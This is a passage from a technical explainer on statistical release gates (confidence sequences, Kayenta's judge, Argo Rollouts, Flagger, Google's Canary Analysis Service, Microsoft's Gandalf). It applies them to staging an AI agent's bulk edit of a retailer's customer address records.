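Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a label is accepted, while others are quantities, such as the number of days a delivery takes. Comparing the averages of a quantity can hide a fault. Lindon and colleagues use the example of play delay, the time between pressing play and the video starting. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one produces more very long waits, which Netflix's engineers consider a severe fault.

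Their method therefore compares *distribution functions*. A distribution function F(x) gives the share of measurements that are no greater than x. If 80% of parcels arrive within two days, then F(2) = 0.80. With n measurements in each group, the observed functions are near the true ones, and the following formula says how near:

n = 2 log(4/α) / r²

Here log is the natural logarithm, α is the accepted risk of error, and r is the half-width of a band around the observed gap between the two functions. Setting n = 400 and α = 0.05 gives:

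r = √(2 × 4.38 / 400) ≈ 0.15

So the true gap could be up to 15 percentage points above or below the observed one. If 80% of the control's parcels and 68% of the canary's arrived within two days, the band would still include zero at that point.

The band would also miss the fault in the labels, where the gap was 4 points and z was 3.3. The band is wide because it covers every possible value of x at once and assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions. The z test covers only one number and takes into account that rejections are rare. The retailer should use the z test for yes/no signals and keep the band for measurements such as delivery days.

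Showing that two distributions agree within a tolerance requires a half-width of at most half that tolerance. This takes about 3,500 records per group for a tolerance of 10 points and about 14,000 for 5 points. With 400 per group, the retailer can guarantee agreement only to within 30 points.

### A dozen metrics at once

A harmless change fails a test at the 5% level one time in twenty, so the risk of a false alarm grows as a gate adds tests. For 12 independent metrics that are all sound:

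chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Testing each metric at the 2% level lowers the chance of a false alarm to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. To keep the total near 5%, the gate would have to test each metric at about 0.4%, which requires a z of nearly 2.9. The retailer's z of 3.3 would still exceed that threshold, but smaller faults would be easier to miss. Real metrics overlap, since a rejected label may also lead to a late parcel and a complaint, so the true chance of a false alarm is usually below 46%.

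The correction for testing several metrics depends on the promotion rule. If every metric must lie within its margin, adding metrics increases the chance of holding up a sound change but not of promoting a harmful one, because one bad metric is enough to block promotion.

KL and colleagues describe a tool that Meta built to reduce false alarms. The tool shows what results a revised check would have given on the past 30 days of data, including known incidents. Over a year, this and other improvements cut Meta's false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 random failures and found that Meta's figures understated the rate by only 0.5%.

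A one-off bulk action has no such history to replay, but the retailer can split some untouched records into two random groups and run all 12 comparisons between them. The agent has changed neither group, so any alarm is false.

### Looking again and again

The retailer can check labels all at once, but deliveries and complaints arrive over weeks, and people will want to look at them every morning. With an ordinary test, each look is another chance to find a significant gap by luck. With five evenly spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%.

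Lindon and colleagues simulated the extreme case of repeated testing. In each of 100 runs, they drew two streams of numbers from the same distribution and tested for a difference after every new pair, up to 5,000 numbers per stream. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares distributions, raised a false alarm in 64 runs, and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, did so in 57. Netflix developers had been repeating Kayenta's tests in this way to catch faults early, although the tests are valid only when run once.

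The remedy is a *confidence sequence*. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable at a single sample size chosen beforehand. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines a confidence sequence by a stronger condition, in which θ is the true value and Cₜ is the interval at look t:

P(θ lies in Cₜ for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. The retailer can therefore stop after any look at the data, for any reason, and the 95% guarantee still holds for the interval at that point.

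*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing* (Howard and Ramdas, 2019) shows how such a guarantee is possible. It uses a score that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average if the hypothesis being tested is true. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 1/α to at most α. In the same way, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20.

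Complaints make a simple example. If the reformatting is harmless, each new complaint is equally likely to come from the 400 canary customers or the 400 control customers. If it multiplies complaints by ten, the chance that a complaint comes from the canary is 10/11. The score grows by the ratio of these probabilities:

canary complaint: score × (10/11) / (1/2) = score × 1.82

control complaint: score × (1/11) / (1/2) = score × 0.18

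The gate stops the rollout when the score reaches 20. Five canary complaints in a row bring it to 19.9, and a sixth brings it to 36. Even if the retailer updates the score after every complaint for a year, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5%.

Even with the guarantee, the score would take roughly nine weeks to reach 20 at 0.8 complaints a week from the canary. If the retailer compares the canary with all 39,600 untouched customers and adjusts the two ratios to match, the wait falls to about three weeks.

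This is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. *AgentAssay* (2026) adapts the test to check whether a new version of an AI agent is worse than the old one, since each trial can cost between one cent and a dollar. The adapted test reports a regression only if the difference is both statistically significant and larger than a set size. This avoids rejecting a version over a trivial difference, but a "no regression" verdict may still mean there were too few trials.

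### The Netflix method step by step

Lindon and colleagues use confidence sequences to compare whole distributions. They start by replacing the ordinary band with a wider one by Howard and Ramdas, which holds at every sample size. For one group, its half-width is:

ε = 0.85 × √((log log(e × n) + 0.8 × log(1612/α)) / n)

Each band uses α/2 because there are two groups. With n = 400 and α = 0.05, each has a half-width of about 0.14, so the half-width for the gap between the groups is about 0.28, compared with 0.15 for the ordinary band. Allowing unlimited looks therefore makes the band almost twice as wide, in line with Howard and Ramdas's estimate of a factor of about two.

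The next step is to define "worse". Lindon and colleagues use *stochastic ordering*. The canary's delivery times are stochastically less than or equal to the control's if, for every number of days x, at least as large a share of the canary's parcels has arrived:

F_canary(x) ≥ F_control(x) for all x

If this holds, the canary is at least as good for anyone who prefers shorter waits, so the engineers don't have to agree on how much worse a six-day wait is than a three-day one. But sometimes neither group is ahead at every waiting time. The canary might have more parcels arriving within one day but fewer within five, and a person would then have to judge which matters more.

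The null hypothesis is that the canary is no worse than the control. The test rejects it as soon as the whole band for F_canary(x) − F_control(x) lies below zero at any x. For the retailer, this means that for some number of days x, the share of parcels that arrived within x days is clearly lower in the canary than in the control.

A harmless change would probably never trigger that rule, so the test could run forever. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a rule for accepting a change. The developer sets a tolerance, and the test ends once the lower edge of the band is above minus that tolerance at every x. With a tolerance of 10 points, this means the canary's share is nowhere more than 10 points below the control's.

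With 400 deliveries per group, the retailer could reject only if the observed gap exceeded 28 points somewhere. Accepting within a 10-point tolerance would take at least 3,200 deliveries per group even if the observed distributions matched exactly, and up to about 13,000 otherwise. So after the first stage, the retailer usually could neither reject nor accept. The gate needs a third result, "not enough evidence yet", which should lead to a hold.

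The paper also turns the bands into p-values that remain valid when a team checks the results repeatedly. The team can apply the usual corrections for multiple metrics to these p-values.

### Two faults at Netflix

Lindon and colleagues illustrate the method with two canary tests of Netflix apps. In one, the new version increased the play delay, and the p-value fell below 1% after about 65 seconds. By 100 seconds, the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds, and the 75th percentile by between 51 and 635 milliseconds.

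In the other test, a bug stopped videos from playing on some devices. A failed start has no delay to measure, so the method analyzed the time between successful starts in each group, where longer gaps meant fewer starts. The p-value fell below 1% after 11.08 seconds. According to the paper, the older single-use tests would have taken 30 minutes or more to detect these faults.

These cases show that the method can find real faults quickly, but both are successes the authors chose. The paper doesn't report how many canaries were evaluated, how many faulty versions passed or how often a sound version was stopped. The 30-minute figure for the existing approach is the authors' own, and no published side-by-side trial supports it.

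The speed also depends on Netflix's traffic. The paper omits the numbers from its graphs' axes for confidentiality, so readers can't tell how many plays occurred in those 65 seconds. By the formula above, detecting an observed gap of 10 points at the 1% level takes about 3,600 measurements per group. A large streaming service may collect these in seconds. The retailer's canary customers might place 15 orders a night, so collecting that many would take eight months.

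### Assumptions that a bulk action breaks, and later methods

Howard and Ramdas assume that the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution. An agent that chooses the order in which it processes records breaks this assumption. If it starts with the shortest addresses, most of those with apartments come last. A gate that runs after 300 of the 400 records may detect no problem and promote before the agent has reached the difficult ones. The script that picks the canary should also shuffle it, or the gate should wait until the agent has finished the stage.

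Skipped records cause a similar bias, because the gate then compares only the easy records in the canary with a control group that contains both easy and hard ones. It should compare the groups as the script assigned them, including the skipped records.

An agent's mistakes may also come in groups. If it handles ten addresses in each call to the model, one misunderstanding can spoil all ten. The canary's 400 addresses then come from only 40 calls. If 3% of calls go wrong, there is about a 30% chance that the canary contains no damage. If the 400 addresses failed independently at the same rate, that chance would be almost zero. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (2026) extends confidence sequences to outcomes that come in groups. Its guarantee is approximate and assumes that monitoring starts after enough data have accumulated, and 40 calls may be too few. The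 retailer could instead have the agent handle one address per call.

The same customer may also supply several measurements. Spotify's *Bringing Sequential Testing to Experiments with Longitudinal Data (Part 2)* calls this the "peeking problem 2.0". In its simulation, standard sequential tests raised too many false alarms when the metric kept adding new observations from the same users. The retailer's eight months of orders from 400 customers would have this problem, so it would be safer to count only each customer's first order after the change.

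For event counts, the Netflix method assumes that the typical time between events stays constant during the test. Lindon and colleagues consider this reasonable for a test that ends within seconds, but not for a rarely used device whose data arrive slowly. They don't know how much a change in that time would raise the false-alarm rate, since it would affect both groups equally. Complaints to the retailer arrive even more slowly and rise before holidays.

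The complaint score above avoids this problem because a holiday rush raises complaints in both groups but doesn't change the chance that a given complaint comes from the canary. Lindon and Malek (2022) develop sequential tests for counts whose rates vary over time, and use errors in canary tests as one example. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* gives confidence sequences for the accumulated rates in both groups and for the difference between them, intended for events such as support calls and crashes.

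Data from before the change can shorten the wait. Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, use each device's earlier performance to predict its later performance. Their test then compares only the part of performance that the prediction doesn't explain. In software tests at Netflix, this halved the number of samples needed on average. The retailer could use each customer's past deliveries in the same way, because someone on a remote island gets late parcels with or without the agent.

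The retailer also knows how many records there are, which a web service usually doesn't. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* argues that the choice of method should depend on whether data arrive in batches or continuously and whether the team can estimate the largest sample it will reach. Spotify uses *group sequential tests*, which divide the allowed false-alarm risk among the looks at the data. This approach suits a label job that runs once a night on a known number of records.

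*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that a test planned for a fixed number of observations can be converted into one that is also valid at every earlier point and gives the same result at the end. At each point, the new version tracks the probability that the final test will reject, given the data so far and assuming the change is harmless. A retailer that plans to judge exactly 400 labels could therefore check the result as the labels are judged, without needing a wider band at the end.

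Delayed outcomes are harder, because a damaged address causes no complaint until the customer orders something. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) treats the random assignment as the only source of chance, and allows items to differ from each other, enter at different times and respond after different delays. The method estimates how many failures would have occurred by now if all the items had received the change, by dividing the observed failures in the changed group by the probability of being in that group. If each address has a 1% chance of joining the canary and a 1% chance of joining the control, 20 rejected labels in the canary give an estimate of 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 rejections across the whole table. Four in the control give an estimate of 400 if the agent had changed nothing.

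In a real canary test of software whose memory use could grow until a device ran out, the method detected an increase in crashes almost immediately. Some devices may take minutes to crash and others hours. In a simulation with 500 items and 200 random assignments, the confidence sequence contained the true difference at every moment in 99% of runs, against a target of 95%.

The simulated change looked better at first because its benefits arrived sooner, but the old version eventually produced more in total. Lindon and Kallus therefore stress that the result covers only what has happened so far. If the retailer has received no excess complaints after a week, it can't assume that none will follow.

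The method still requires that changing one item doesn't affect another item's outcome, which rules out the crowded sorting desk. It also requires a single version of the change. A software canary normally meets this condition, because the same program that serves 5% of users will later serve everyone. An agent may violate it by writing a new script for the second stage, or by interpreting each address separately and treating similar ones differently. Even with careful statistics, 400 good results from one script are little evidence about another. The retailer can meet the condition by having the agent write one conversion program, testing it on the canary and running the same file, unchanged, in every later stage.

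## How Kayenta turns measurements into a pass or fail

To turn a retailer's dozen metrics into one decision about the next stage, Kayenta tests each metric separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. Its rules are public, so anyone can work out what result it would give for the address table.

### From Netflix's internal system to open source

Netflix built an automated canary system in the mid-2010s, when it ran more than 700 services and engineers disagreed about what their graphs showed. Sanden's *Automating Operational Decisions in Real-time* gives an example with 100 servers. Six run the new version as the canary, six run the old version as a control, and 88 carry on as before. Every few minutes the system divided each metric's average in the canary by its average in the control and classified the ratio as high, low or matching. The score was the percentage of metrics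 that matched, and the release continued if it was above 95%.

Over eight weeks the system ran 12,482 analyses, and 16% of them failed. Sanden doesn't say how many of those failures came from real faults, but he warns that a metric can differ from the control without anything being wrong, and that a single odd server can skew the result.

Kayenta uses a statistical test, whereas Netflix's earlier internal system used a ratio of averages. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe Kayenta as an evolution of that system. Netflix's Greg Burrell says in the same announcement that Kayenta can handle configuration and data changes as well as new code. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported the open-source release on April 10.

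The project is still active. CD Foundation's *Spinnaker* (2026), a roadmap post from August, previewed release 2026.3.0, which lets Kayenta read metrics from the ClickHouse database and updates the code that connects it to Amazon's cloud.

Netflix doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it still runs Kayenta. In 2018 Burrell called automated canary analysis essential to Netflix's deployments and expected Kayenta to make thousands of judgments a day by year's end. Four years later, Lindon and colleagues at Netflix proposed replacing its single-use tests with ones that developers could safely check repeatedly. The 2026 release also deprecates Spinnaker's support for Titus, a container platform Netflix created, because too few people contribute to it. Netflix has probably moved some of its canaries to newer statistical methods.

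### Missing readings and outliers

Kayenta's default judge is NetflixACAJudge, and Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes its rules. Kayenta first fetches each metric for the canary and the control, usually from a time-series database. The judge then handles missing readings, optionally removes outliers, compares the two groups and computes the score.

Monitoring systems often mark a missing reading as NaN, "not a number". The team chooses for each metric what the judge should do with these:

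| Setting | Result if the canary or control has no readings |
|---|---|
| Remove (the default) | The judge labels the metric "Nodata" and leaves it out of its group's score |
| Remove, with "must have data" switched on | The metric counts as a failure |
| Replace | The judge fills the gaps with zeros and compares the groups as usual |

Spinnaker recommends replacing missing values in error counts, where no reading may mean that no errors occurred, and using "must have data" for metrics that should always have readings.

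To remove outliers, the judge finds the 25th and 75th percentiles of the readings, Q1 and Q3, and the distance between them, which statisticians call the interquartile range (IQR). It also finds the 1st and 99th percentiles, P1 and P99. By default it then keeps everything between these limits:

lower limit = the smaller of P1 and Q1 − 3 × IQR

upper limit = the larger of P99 and Q3 + 3 × IQR

Suppose the middle half of the label job's running times lies between 10 and 14 minutes, and P99 is 30 minutes. The IQR is 4 minutes, so Q3 + 3 × IQR is 26 minutes. The upper limit is the larger of 26 and 30, so the judge drops only runs longer than 30 minutes. The usual outlier rule would also drop runs between 26 and 30 minutes.

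The rule is dangerous for yes/no outcomes. If accepted labels are coded as 0 and rejected ones as 1, a set of 400 labels with four rejections has both quartiles at 0 and P99 below 1, so the judge deletes all four rejections as outliers. A team that feeds in yes/no results should leave this option off.

### How the judge tests one metric

The judge uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which is based on how the readings rank against each other and doesn't assume a bell curve. To estimate how far the canary has shifted, the judge uses the *Hodges–Lehmann estimate*, which is the median difference across all pairs of one canary reading and one control reading. It then calculates a 98% confidence interval for the shift.

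An interval that excludes zero isn't enough for the judge to flag the metric. It must also lie entirely outside a tolerance band around zero:

tolerance band = ± 0.25 × |Hodges–Lehmann estimate|

Suppose labels for reformatted addresses take an estimated 10 milliseconds longer to print, and the band runs from −2.5 to +2.5 milliseconds. If the interval for the shift runs from 4 to 16 milliseconds, it lies entirely above the band, and the judge can classify the metric as "High". If the interval runs from 2 to 18, it overlaps the band, and the metric gets a "Pass" even though the interval excludes zero.

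The band shrinks along with the estimated difference, so a slowdown of a tenth of a millisecond can still clear it if the measurements are precise enough. Whether a difference clears the band therefore depends on how precise the estimate is relative to its size. Spinnaker, however, describes the band as a dead zone in which the judge ignores small differences.

To filter out trivial differences, the team sets a second condition, the *effect size*. By default this is the canary's mean divided by the control's. With an allowed increase of 1.2, the judge returns "High" only if the canary's readings are significantly higher and its mean is more than 20% higher. The default is 1.0, so any significant increase qualifies. If either mean is zero, the ratio is undefined, so the judge relies on the test alone. For counts that are often zero, Spinnaker suggests a different measure, the share of pairs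 in which the canary's reading is higher than the control's.

The team also sets which direction of change matters for each metric. The retailer would tell the judge to look for increases in rejected labels and ignore decreases. Where drops matter, as with parcels delivered at the first attempt, the judge classifies a significant drop as "Low".

### From labels to a score

Teams put their metrics into groups and usually give each group a weight. The judge scores each group by the share of its metrics that passed:

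group score = 100 × metrics that passed / metrics with a result

summary score = weighted average of the group scores

Kayenta leaves metrics labeled "Nodata" out of the calculation. If every metric in a group is "Nodata", the group gets a score of 100. Groups with no assigned weight split whatever the other groups leave over, so if the assigned weights add up to 100, those groups get a weight of zero.

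Kayenta compares the score with two thresholds to decide the result. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass threshold of 95 and a marginal threshold of 75, and adjusting both with experience. A score of exactly 95 passes.

Suppose the retailer has set up three groups for the address change, and the judge has correctly flagged a rise in rejected labels:

| Group | Weight | Metrics | Results | Group score |
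|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | failed writes, database timeouts | 2 of 2 pass | 100 |
| Downstream jobs | 40 | label job's running time, invoice errors, rejected labels | 2 of 3 pass | 66.7 |
| Complaints | 20 | delivery complaints | no data | 100 |

summary score = 0.40 × 100 + 0.40 × 66.7 + 0.20 × 100 = 86.7

The retailer gets 40 points because the database accepted the writes and another 20 because nobody has complained yet. The verdict is therefore "marginal", although the courier is already rejecting labels.

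If the retailer marks rejected labels as a critical metric, the score falls to 0 when the judge classifies that metric as "High" or "Low" and the effect exceeds its critical threshold, which the team can set separately. With 20 rejections in the canary and 4 in the control, the ratio is 5, well above the 1.5 that Spinnaker uses in one of its examples.

The effect of a marginal score depends on the setup. Kaul and Phillips describe it as a possible trigger for human approval. Spinnaker's guide describes an analysis with several runs, where a score below the marginal threshold stops the canary immediately and the final run must reach the pass threshold. Under these rules, a score of 86.7 would let the canary continue after an early run but would fail it on the final run.

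That rule makes sense for software, because the canary usually stays the same size between runs. But if the retailer treated each stage as one run, a score of 86.7 after the first 400 addresses would let the agent start on the next 4,000. A marginal score should put a bulk action on hold.

### When missing data looks like good news

In the example, the complaints group has no data, but it adds as much to the score as it would if the retailer had counted complaints for a month and found no increase. If the retailer switches on "must have data" for complaints, the missing metric counts as a failure and the group scores 0. The total then falls to 66.7, which is below the marginal threshold, so the canary fails even though the retailer has learned nothing new about the addresses.

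Neither verdict is right, because 400 customers are too few for complaints to be a useful signal. It would be better to leave complaints out until the second stage and divide their weight between the other groups, which would give a score of 83.3.

Kayenta guards against missing data by setting the score to 0 if half or more of the metrics are "Nodata". If the judge runs an hour after the agent finishes, before any labels have printed, four of the six metrics are missing (the three downstream metrics and complaints), so the canary fails automatically.

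Now suppose the retailer adds four more database metrics to the errors group, such as processor use and the number of open connections. Four of the ten metrics are missing, which is under half. The errors group scores 100 because the database is fine, and the other two groups score 100 because they have no data. The address change therefore gets an overall score of 100 before anyone has tried to print a label.

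Replacing missing values with zeros removes the safeguard, because the metric no longer counts as missing. In one of Spinnaker's examples, neither group has any error readings, the judge fills in zeros for both, and the metric passes because the data are identical. That result is correct if there were no errors, but wrong if the label job crashed before recording its rejections. If recording fails only for the canary, its zeros will be lower than the control's real error readings, and a metric set to fail only on increases will pass.

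In a talk that LaunchDarkly published soon after Kayenta's release, the Netflix engineer Michael Graff explained that when readings are sparse, the software has to guess whether data are missing or the true value is zero. The retailer can avoid this by having the label job record how many labels it tried to print and how many it rejected, even when that number is zero. The count of attempted labels should always exist, so the retailer should switch on "must have data" for it.

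Marking a metric as critical may not solve the problem either. According to Spinnaker's list of automatic failures, the score drops to zero when the judge classifies a critical metric as "High" or "Low". The list doesn't cover a critical metric with no readings, unless at least half of all metrics have no readings. The retailer should test this by switching off the rejection log in a trial run.

### When noisy data passes

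A "Pass" label means that the judge found no significant difference. In another of Spinnaker's examples, response time rises by 23%, above the 20% the team allows, but the metric passes because the readings vary so much that the interval overlaps the tolerance band. With steadier readings, the judge would have flagged the same 23% rise.

A canary with little data is therefore more likely to pass, as with any gate that blocks only significant differences. Graff said the algorithm should have about 45 readings per metric, close to Spinnaker's 50. A label job that reports once a night gives the canary and the control only four readings each in four nights. Those eight readings can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. Even if all four canary nights were worse than all four control nights, a result that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 2 times in 70, or 2.9%, which is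 too often for a rank test to reach 98% confidence.

Graff's remedy for slow canaries was to take readings every five or ten seconds instead of every minute. That works for a service with constant traffic, where each interval contains new requests. It doesn't help the retailer, because reading one night's 15 labels more often doesn't produce more labels.

Repeated readings of the same count can even create false confidence. Monitoring systems often store the latest value of a count once a minute. Suppose the label job has rejected 5 canary addresses and 4 control addresses, a difference that could easily be chance. After an hour, the database holds sixty readings of 5 and sixty readings of 4. When each group has only one distinct value, the judge adds a tiny amount of random noise so that the test can run. Every canary reading is still higher than every control reading, so the judge flags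 the metric as "High" because of one extra rejection.

### Time series and single items

Kayenta's judge was designed for readings over time, such as a service's error rate each minute. A bulk action instead produces one outcome per item, so the obvious way to use the judge is to give it those outcomes directly, with 0 for an accepted address and 1 for a rejected one.

Kayenta's Mann–Whitney comparison misses a fault that affects one address in twenty, because the fault doesn't move the median difference between canary and control. With 20 rejections among 400 canary addresses and 4 among 400 control addresses, an ordinary z test gives 3.3, a clear warning. Mann–Whitney compares each canary address with each control address, which makes 160,000 pairs. In 94% of them both addresses had the same outcome, so the median difference is 0. By the standard method, both ends of its 98% interval are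 also 0, and the judge therefore returns "Pass".

Grouping the addresses into batches helps only if the batches are big enough. Splitting 400 addresses into 50 batches would supply the recommended 50 readings, but each batch would hold only 8 addresses. About two-thirds of the canary's batches would then contain no rejections, so the median difference would still be 0.

With batches of 40 addresses, the canary would average 2 rejections per batch and the control 0.4. The median difference would then be 1 or 2, and the judge would usually return "High". Fifty such batches need 2,000 changed addresses and 2,000 untouched ones. The retailer has enough only after the second stage. The untouched ones can be addresses the agent hasn't reached, since the lookup can run on those too.

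The batches should be random and equal in size. Kayenta expects each reading to have a time, so the retailer can number the batches and record them as if they were a minute apart. These invented times don't affect the result because the ranking ignores the order of the batches. Both groups must use the same metric labels. According to Spinnaker, Kayenta may fail to compare them if, for example, each server's label includes that server's name.

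A different judge is better for the first 400 addresses. Kayenta lets teams replace the default judge with their own and keep the rest of the system. The retailer's judge could run the z test on rejections, or count the addresses that the lookup accepts in the saved copy but rejects in the new version. It could also return "not enough evidence" when readings exist but are too few, a case the default judge has no label for.

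The exact checks should stay outside the score. If 12 of 400 records have lost an apartment number, most batches of 8 contain none of the 12, so the default judge would pass that metric too.

Kayenta doesn't need Spinnaker for this. Graff's co-speaker, the Google engineer Matt Duftler, pointed out that other programs can call Kayenta directly. One team that wanted Kayenta but couldn't use all of Spinnaker built a separate interface called Referee.

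### Testing the judge before trusting it

Graff recommends running a canary that compares a version with itself. If that canary fails, the metrics are probably poor or the existing code is broken. The retailer can do this by comparing two random groups of untouched addresses, as suggested earlier for false alarms.

The retailer can test for missed faults just as easily by copying a few thousand addresses, removing the apartment number from 3% of them, and running the label lookup on the copy. If the judge passes the damaged copy, the configuration is too weak, and the retailer can change it before the agent touches a live record. Spinnaker's retrospective mode helps because it analyzes stored readings without waiting for new ones.

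Spinnaker's guidance and Kaul and Phillips both advise against using the servers already in production as the control for the canary. Those servers have been running for weeks and have full caches, so they behave differently from a program that has just started. Kayenta's users therefore start fresh copies of the old version alongside the canary, typically three of each.

A bulk action can have a similar problem. If every write to a customer record triggers an email saying "your details have changed", the canary customers may contact support about the email rather than their address. The retailer could have a script re-save the addresses of another 400 customers unchanged. If complaints rise in this group too, the email is the likely cause.

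### Fixed thresholds in Argo Rollouts and Flagger

Argo Rollouts and Flagger, two widely used release tools, take a simpler approach. Both work with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. They increase the new version's share of traffic in steps while checking its metrics against fixed limits.

In the main example of Argo Rollouts' *Analysis & Progressive Delivery*, the tool adds 20% of traffic every ten minutes and measures the share of successful requests every five minutes. A measurement below 95% counts as a failure. Three failures abort the release and send all traffic back to the old version. The team can choose how many failures to tolerate, and the default is none.

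Flagger's *How it works* describes an example release whose share of traffic rises in steps of 5% to a maximum of 50%, with checks every minute. Ten failed checks lead to a rollback. Flagger's *Metrics Analysis* lists two built-in metrics, the share of successful requests and the response time. In the example, at least 99% of requests must succeed, and at least 99% must take no more than 500 milliseconds.

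| | Kayenta's default judge | Argo Rollouts | Flagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Canary against control | Measurement against a fixed limit | Measurement against a fixed range |
| Readings needed | About 50 per metric | One is enough | One per check |
| Between pass and fail | "Marginal" score | "Inconclusive", which pauses the rollout | Manual approval through a call to an outside program |
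| Missing data | Left out, failed or set to zero | Depends on how the team writes the condition | Not specified in either guide |

Fixed limits suit the retailer's exact checks. "Missing apartment numbers must equal 0" needs only one number from one run, and the reason for a failure is obvious. Signals that vary, such as late parcels, need a control. Argo Rollouts can run a control and a canary side by side, but the team has to write the code that compares them.

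A fixed limit also works only if it is set correctly. One of the Argo Rollouts examples accepts an *error* rate of up to 95%, probably because someone copied the condition from the success rate. A Flagger example for the monitoring tool Splunk sets a maximum success rate of 99%, so taken literally it would reject a version that never fails. Both examples come from official documentation that teams are likely to copy, and an agent that drafts its own gate settings could copy them too. Testing the gate with known good and bad values would catch either mistake.

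Argo Rollouts handles middle results better than Kayenta. A team can set one condition for success, such as at least 90%, and another for failure, such as below 50%. Anything in between is "Inconclusive", and the rollout pauses until a person resumes or aborts it. For the label lookup, the retailer could promote if at most 1% of the addresses are newly rejected, roll back above 3%, and hold in between. With 12 new rejections out of 400, the rate is exactly 3%, so the agent would wait for a person.

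Missing data needs the same care as in Kayenta. If a team writes only a success condition, such as "at least 0.95", a missing value fails. If it writes both a success and a failure condition, a missing value satisfies neither and the rollout pauses. But the guide also shows how to make missing values count as successes, and for one data source it replaces an empty result with zero, which then passes an error limit of 5%. The retailer should write both conditions so that a missing value pauses the rollout.

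An analysis can also pass because it ends before any evidence arrives. Argo Rollouts can run an analysis in the background while the rollout proceeds. When the rollout finishes, the tool ends any open-ended analysis and counts it as successful unless it has already recorded too many failures. An agent could finish all three stages in an afternoon, before the label job has run once, and the analysis would succeed. Another setting, for releases that switch all traffic at once, promotes the new version after a set number of seconds and marks an unfinished analysis as successful. For changes to records, every analysis should instead be *inline*, which means it blocks the next step until it has a result.

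Both tools withdraw a release by redirecting traffic, which doesn't restore changed records. The retailer can reuse the conditions and the pause, but it has to write its own rollback to restore the records from the saved copy.

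## Records of gates in use at Google, Microsoft and other companies

Kayenta's public rules show what verdict it would return for a set of measurements, but not how often its verdicts are right. The best evidence on that comes from companies' reports on their own gates. None of these reports describes a trial in which a random share of changes skipped the gate, and nearly all the changes they cover are software releases rather than edits to records.

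### Google's Canary Analysis Service

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a gate that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes to Google's live systems every day, including new programs, settings and datasets. The service only observes production. A separate rollout tool applies the change to part of a system, specifies which processes are the canary and which are the control, and requests a verdict. The service compares the two groups and returns PASS or FAIL, or NONE if its own infrastructure was down. The rollout tool then continues, rolls back or alerts a person. For the retailer, the script that starts each stage would be the rollout tool, and it should treat NONE as a hold.

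The service deliberately returns no confidence score or p-value. With a score, every rollout tool would need its own rule for when to act, and Google wanted that decision in one place. The choice is even more sensible with an agent, which can find reasons to treat 86.7 out of 100, the score Kayenta would give the retailer's canary, as good enough but has little room to interpret a FAIL.

A single failed check fails the whole evaluation. Under this rule, the rise in rejected labels would have stopped the address change, whereas Kayenta averaged it with healthy database metrics. The rule also causes more false alarms, and to limit these, the service learns which failures are normal.

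### How retries can teach a gate to accept a fault

For each check, Google's service looks at past verdicts on the same program and calculates:

pass ratio = passes / (passes + failures + NONE verdicts)

Each check has a minimum ratio. If the actual ratio isn't above it, the service treats a failure as expected and ignores it. A metric that always jumps after a restart therefore soon stops blocking releases.

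Suppose a check with a minimum pass ratio of 0.9 has passed 20 times. A faulty version fails it, and the team resubmits that version unchanged. After three failures the pass ratio is 20/23 (0.87), so the service ignores the fourth failure and the faulty version passes. With a minimum of 0.5, the team would need 20 failures first. The real service weights past verdicts by age and similarity, so its numbers would differ.

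Google wanted some retries to succeed, because a new version can be unusual and still be an improvement. Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that a user who keeps retrying can also make the service treat a dangerous anomaly as normal. They expect this risk to shrink as people come to trust the tool and investigate failures instead of retrying. That expectation depends on human habits, and an agent with a retry loop could make four attempts before anyone reads the first alert, so a gate for bulk actions shouldn't learn from repeated attempts at the same change.

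This design suits a one-off job poorly for two other reasons. When a metric has no history, the service tries to build one by re-running past evaluations, and if it can't, it uses its most generous setting. The address table has no such history. The learned checks are also purely relative, and they work very badly when a value is normally zero, as the count of missing apartment numbers is.

Davidovič and Beyer report that users have also ignored correct canary failures and pushed broken releases. They attribute many of these incidents to mistrust of complex automation. Google responded by having the service explain each verdict in plain words and graphs.

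### How Microsoft's Gandalf picks out the guilty release

Comparing a canary with a control shows that something is wrong, but not which of several simultaneous changes caused it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the gate that Microsoft built for Azure, its cloud platform. Azure then had more than 300 deployments a day, and about 45% of its clusters (groups of machines) received more than one on the same day. The retailer would face a small version of this problem if someone updated the label program on the night of the address change.

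Gandalf first groups error messages into fault types. It forecasts each type's hourly count from the past 30 days and flags a count more than four standard deviations from the forecast. It then looks at every machine with the fault. Each fault counts as a *vote* against the components deployed on that machine before it, and as a *veto* in favor of those deployed after it, since a release can't cause a fault that came first. Gandalf adds up the votes in four windows after deployment (1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours, and the whole time so far) and the vetoes over the 72 hours before it. The score is the sum over the four windows of:

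weight × log((votes − vetoes + 1) / (vetoes + 1))

The formula applies only to windows where votes outnumber vetoes. The weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a deployment count most.

Suppose 30 faults of a new type appear within a day of a network update, 20 of them in the first hour. The same machines received a storage update two days earlier. With natural logarithms, the network update scores 8 × log 21 + 7 × log 31, or about 48. The storage update gets votes only in the two longest windows, so it scores 3 × log 31, or about 10. If the fault had already occurred 25 times in the three days before the network update, that update's score would fall to about −10.

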